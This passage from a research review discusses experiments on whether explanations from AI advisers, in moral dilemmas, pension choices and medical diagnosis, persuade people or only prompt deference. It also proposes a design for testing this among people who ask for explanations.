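Experiments need to vary the bonus and the certainty of the predictions independently, because both affect how much a participant loses by overriding the AI. One borrower's predicted default risk was below 10 per cent and the other's was above 90, so approving the second would almost certainly have lost the lender money. Only an explanation that revealed a serious problem could have justified doing so, and even a careful and fair-minded participant might reasonably have expected the explanation to make no difference.

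## When people accept a verdict after seeing its explanation, have they been convinced?

Suppose a participant asks whether brown eggs are more nutritious than white eggs, sees the verdict "myth", reads that nutrient content depends on the hen's feed, and answers "myth". There are three ways she could have come to accept the verdict:

- The reasons convinced her, so she can now see for herself why the statement is a myth.
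- She took the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. An AI that could explain its answer seemed likely to be right, but she didn't weigh the reasons themselves.
- She deferred whatever the reasons were, and would have adopted the verdict without any.

Her path is the same in all three cases. Researchers can distinguish them by keeping the verdict the same and randomly assigning people different explanations.

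| Why people accept the verdict | Explanation removed | Reasons made weak or irrelevant | Reasons made absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons convince them | Acceptance falls | Acceptance falls | Acceptance falls |
| The presence of reasons reassures them | Acceptance falls | Little change | Little change, unless they notice |
| They defer regardless | No change | No change | No change |

An experiment can also show people an explanation that is wrong but plausible. This is a weaker test, because such an explanation can convince a careful reader who doesn't know enough to spot the mistake.

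### Moral advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies on everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the self-interested option to the altruistic one.

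The first study tested whether the stated source of advice affected people's answers. Its 189 participants read advice written by GPT-4o but labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Participants who read self-interested advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more self-interested than those who read altruistic advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but attributing the advice to him made no significant difference to their answers.

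In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out an AI called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again with its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to give useless advice during the tryout. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The group given useless advice rated AdviceAI's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 in the other group.

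Everyone then saw sensible advice on the dilemma. The published estimates imply that self-interested advice moved people by almost 18 points whether AdviceAI had previously been useful or useless, even though participants said they were less willing to follow the useless version.

This is evidence that people didn't defer to the AI because of its reputation, though the sensible advice may have partly repaired that reputation. Participants who had seen the useless version rated AdviceAI's quality at about 0 instead of −33 after reading the sensible advice. The result also doesn't show whether the reasons convinced people or the advice merely looked sound enough to follow.

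The third study separated these possibilities by changing the reasons. All 663 participants received a self-interested recommendation, in one of three versions:

- Good reasons: the arguments from the earlier studies, such as that the uncle would understand and the extra $100 would be useful.
- No reasons: the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text equally long.
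- Absurd reasons: for example, that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards self-interest. Good reasons did not move them significantly further, but absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer case by case, following a recommendation that seems good enough and checking the reasons only for obvious signs that something is wrong.

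There is better evidence that a bare recommendation can move people than that good reasons add nothing to it. If the two groups were the same size, the published averages imply that a recommendation with good reasons moved people by about 9.9 points, 3 more than one without reasons. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 4 points, so good reasons could have added as much as 7 points, doubling the recommendation's effect. The neutral restatement also ended by mentioning the $300 offer, which is the main reason to break the promise. The reversal after absurd reasons was large, but the researchers had not predicted it and advise caution.

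Participants who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers did not move significantly further than other participants' answers. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them is therefore a poor substitute for varying the explanation and measuring how their answers change.

### An argument for or against pushing a stranger

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found the same pattern with a much less ordinary dilemma. In May 2023, 1,269 people in the United States read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. Participants then judged whether pushing the stranger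 was right.

| Advice | Judged pushing right, advice with an argument | Judged pushing right, advice without one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT: don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor: push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor: don't push | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. In three of the four comparisons, slightly fewer people followed the advice when it came with an argument, though none of these differences was significant. If the argument had convinced or even just reassured people, removing it should have reduced the advice's influence.

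The argument did change what people thought of the advice. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6 on average when it came with an argument and 3.49 when it didn't. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people use advice as an easy way out of a dilemma and justify following it afterwards. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody could decline the advice and the researchers didn't measure whether it came as a relief.

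Moral dilemmas may also be a poor test of whether explanations persuade people. Most people already know the arguments about sacrificing one life for five, so a short explanation may tell them nothing new. Explanations did raise accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, where an explanation can show step by step why an answer follows.

### Pension advice with and without a rationale

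Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied a decision with financial consequences but no single right answer. In spring 2024, 400 employed adults in South Korea divided an imaginary pension among eleven investment products, and could revise their choices after seeing an AI's recommendation. Simulated returns on each portfolio determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won.

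The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one from GPT-4o, without naming the model. They also independently randomized whether participants saw a short rationale describing how the portfolio balanced returns against stability. The experiment compares these two portfolios rather than the two models in general.

To measure the advice's influence, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The two groups would have ended up 1 apart if people had copied the advice exactly, and 0 apart if they had ignored it. They ended up 0.37 apart. About 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did made about half of the recommended change on average.

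The gap was 0.324 without a rationale and 0.412 with one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.179). As in the moral studies, a recommendation alone influenced people substantially. But the p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.13, so the rationale's true effect could be anywhere from slightly reducing the advice's influence to increasing it by about two-thirds. The result is too imprecise to rule out persuasion. The experiment also didn't test a poor rationale, so even a clear increase would not have shown whether people weighed the reasons or were reassured that reasons were given.

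### When explanations make both right and wrong verdicts more influential

Explanations changed people's decisions in an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. In 3,855 decisions, 257 medical students in China judged which of five drugs was right for a patient. The researchers call these decisions diagnoses. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw GPT-4o's advice, and divided the points again. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of points on the right drug. GPT-4o was right 73.4 per cent of the time.

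| | Without an explanation | With an explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The abstract of an earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The draft's own results table has the 6.3 and 4.9 of the later version, so those figures are probably the better ones. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

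net effect = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

The net effect is zero when a = loss ÷ (gain + loss).

| Figures used | Net effect at 73.4% AI accuracy | AI accuracy at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 6.3, loss of 4.9 | +3.3 points | 44% |
| Gain of 4.3, loss of 4.6 | +1.9 points | 52% |

On either set of figures, explanations helped on average, and they would have done more harm than good only if the AI had been much less accurate. The calculation assumes that the gain and loss stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. They might not, because students who kept seeing poor advice could become more sceptical of the AI's explanations.

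The explanation mattered most when it contradicted the student. Students who had favoured the right drug and then received wrong advice began with about 80 per cent of their points on that drug. They ended with 36 per cent if they saw only the verdict and 21 per cent if they also saw an explanation. The verdict therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the larger fall, and the explanation for the rest.

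Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's explanations are equally fluent whether its verdict is right or wrong, and that students mistook fluency for evidence of accuracy. Their results can't show whether students relied on fluency or were convinced by the argument itself. A student who doesn't know enough to find the flaw in an argument for the wrong drug may weigh it carefully and still be convinced. To tell the difference, the experiment would have had to include equally long explanations that gave no useful reasons.

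One result suggests that simply being given explanations reassured students. Before seeing the advice on each case, students predicted how much more certain it would make them. On cases where the AI was right, those in the explanation groups expected the advice to close 82 per cent of the gap between their current certainty and complete certainty, compared with 78 per cent in the other groups. They had not yet read the explanation for that case, although explanations on earlier cases could have impressed them.

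Other medical experiments suggest that an explanation's effect depends on how well readers can judge its reasons. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. In a dermatology study by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), explanations made members of the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, whereas experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases. The doctors may have recognised bad reasons or paid less attention to explanations in general.

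Professional knowledge does not always protect people from a bad verdict, even when the explanation reveals its flaw. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes an experiment in which clinicians used deliberately biased AI models, one of which tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. The clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate with these models than without AI, and still 9.1 points less accurate when explanations showed that the model had relied on irrelevant features, such as body fat. These explanations barely helped, whereas absurd reasons put people off in the moral study, perhaps because a sentient laptop is easier to notice than an irrelevant feature in a medical explanation.

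The content of an explanation can affect whether people accept an AI's verdict when they understand what that content means for their decision. Chan's participants, for example, overrode the AI more often after learning that race and gender had affected its verdict.

### Assigned and chosen explanations

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who saw an explanation. That is the right way to find out what would happen if every user saw one, as they would under the transparency rules that Khanna and colleagues criticise. But it doesn't show how explanations affect people who ask for them.

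People who ask for an explanation may read it more closely. Spillner and colleagues' participants often spent under five seconds on explanations they hadn't asked for, so an experiment that shows explanations to everyone probably includes many people who barely read them. Suppose 40 people in 100 would ask for the explanation, and replacing its strong reasons with irrelevant ones would make them 20 percentage points less likely to accept the verdict. If the other 60 never read it, the average difference is only 8 points (0.4 × 20). With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points, so the experiment would probably find no significant effect. Reasons could therefore persuade many of the people who ask for them even if an experiment that shows explanations to everyone finds no effect.

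But people may also ask for an explanation because they want support for what they already think. Suppose a participant believes that the claim about brown eggs is a myth. If the AI agrees, she may open the explanation to enjoy being right, and almost any text would satisfy her. If it disagrees, she may open the explanation to look for a mistake, and strong reasons may not change her mind. People who ask for explanations could therefore be more or less responsive to good reasons than everyone else, and experiments with assigned explanations can't show which.

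### A test among people who ask

Researchers could combine staged disclosure with random assignment. Participants would give a first answer, then choose whether to see the verdict and whether to ask for the explanation. Only the quality of the explanation would be random. For the statement about brown eggs and the verdict "myth", the versions could be:

- Strong reasons: the original explanation about the hen's breed and feed.
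- Irrelevant reasons: brown eggs often cost more than white eggs, and many shops sell both.
- Absurd reasons: brown eggs can't be more nutritious because hens are unable to see brown.
- No reasons: a message that no explanation is available for this statement.

The three explanations should be about equally long. Researchers could check their strength beforehand by showing them to other people without the verdict and asking how strongly the reasons support "myth".

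The invented figures below show how often people might switch to the AI's answer when it contradicts their first one:

| Explanation shown to people who asked | If reasons persuade | If people defer unless the reasons are absurd | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Irrelevant reasons | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| No reasons | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Absurd reasons | 15% | 20% | 20% |

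If people switched much more often when given strong reasons than irrelevant ones, that would indicate persuasion. If they switched equally often with strong reasons, irrelevant reasons and no reasons, that would indicate deference. If they switched just as often even when the reasons were absurd, they would be deferring regardless of the reasons. If they switched less often only when the reasons were absurd, they would be making the minimal check that Landes and colleagues describe.

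Of the 60 people in 100 who switch after strong reasons, 40 would have switched with no explanation. Another 5 switch because some explanation is present (45 − 40), and 15 because of the content of the reasons (60 − 45). This assumes that anyone who would switch with a worse explanation, or none, would also switch with a better one. Some of the 40 may have changed their minds on a second look, or been annoyed not to get the explanation, so 40 is only an estimate of how many deferred to the AI.

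The 40 may include people who found the strong reasons convincing but would have deferred anyway. To help identify them, a follow-up question could ask participants to judge a new statement without the AI, such as "A hen's diet can change the nutrients in her eggs". Someone who understood the reasons should be able to do this, but someone who only adopted the verdict has learned nothing that would help. Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments measured learning in a similar way.

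Participants who open an absurd explanation may stop asking for others, or start reading them more carefully. Researchers could avoid this by varying only the first explanation each participant requests, or reduce it by saving the absurd version until near the end. They would also need to correct any false information before participants leave.

The test would need about 900 participants, slightly more than the food study had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 15-point difference between strong and irrelevant reasons. At the food study's rates, participants would open an explanation on 23 per cent of statements, and perhaps a third of those verdicts would contradict their first answer. The estimate assumes about 170 such cases for each of four versions, with ten statements per participant. Detecting the 5-point difference between irrelevant reasons and none would take about 8,000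 participants. Varying only the first explanation that each participant opens would raise both numbers, because most later requests would no longer count.
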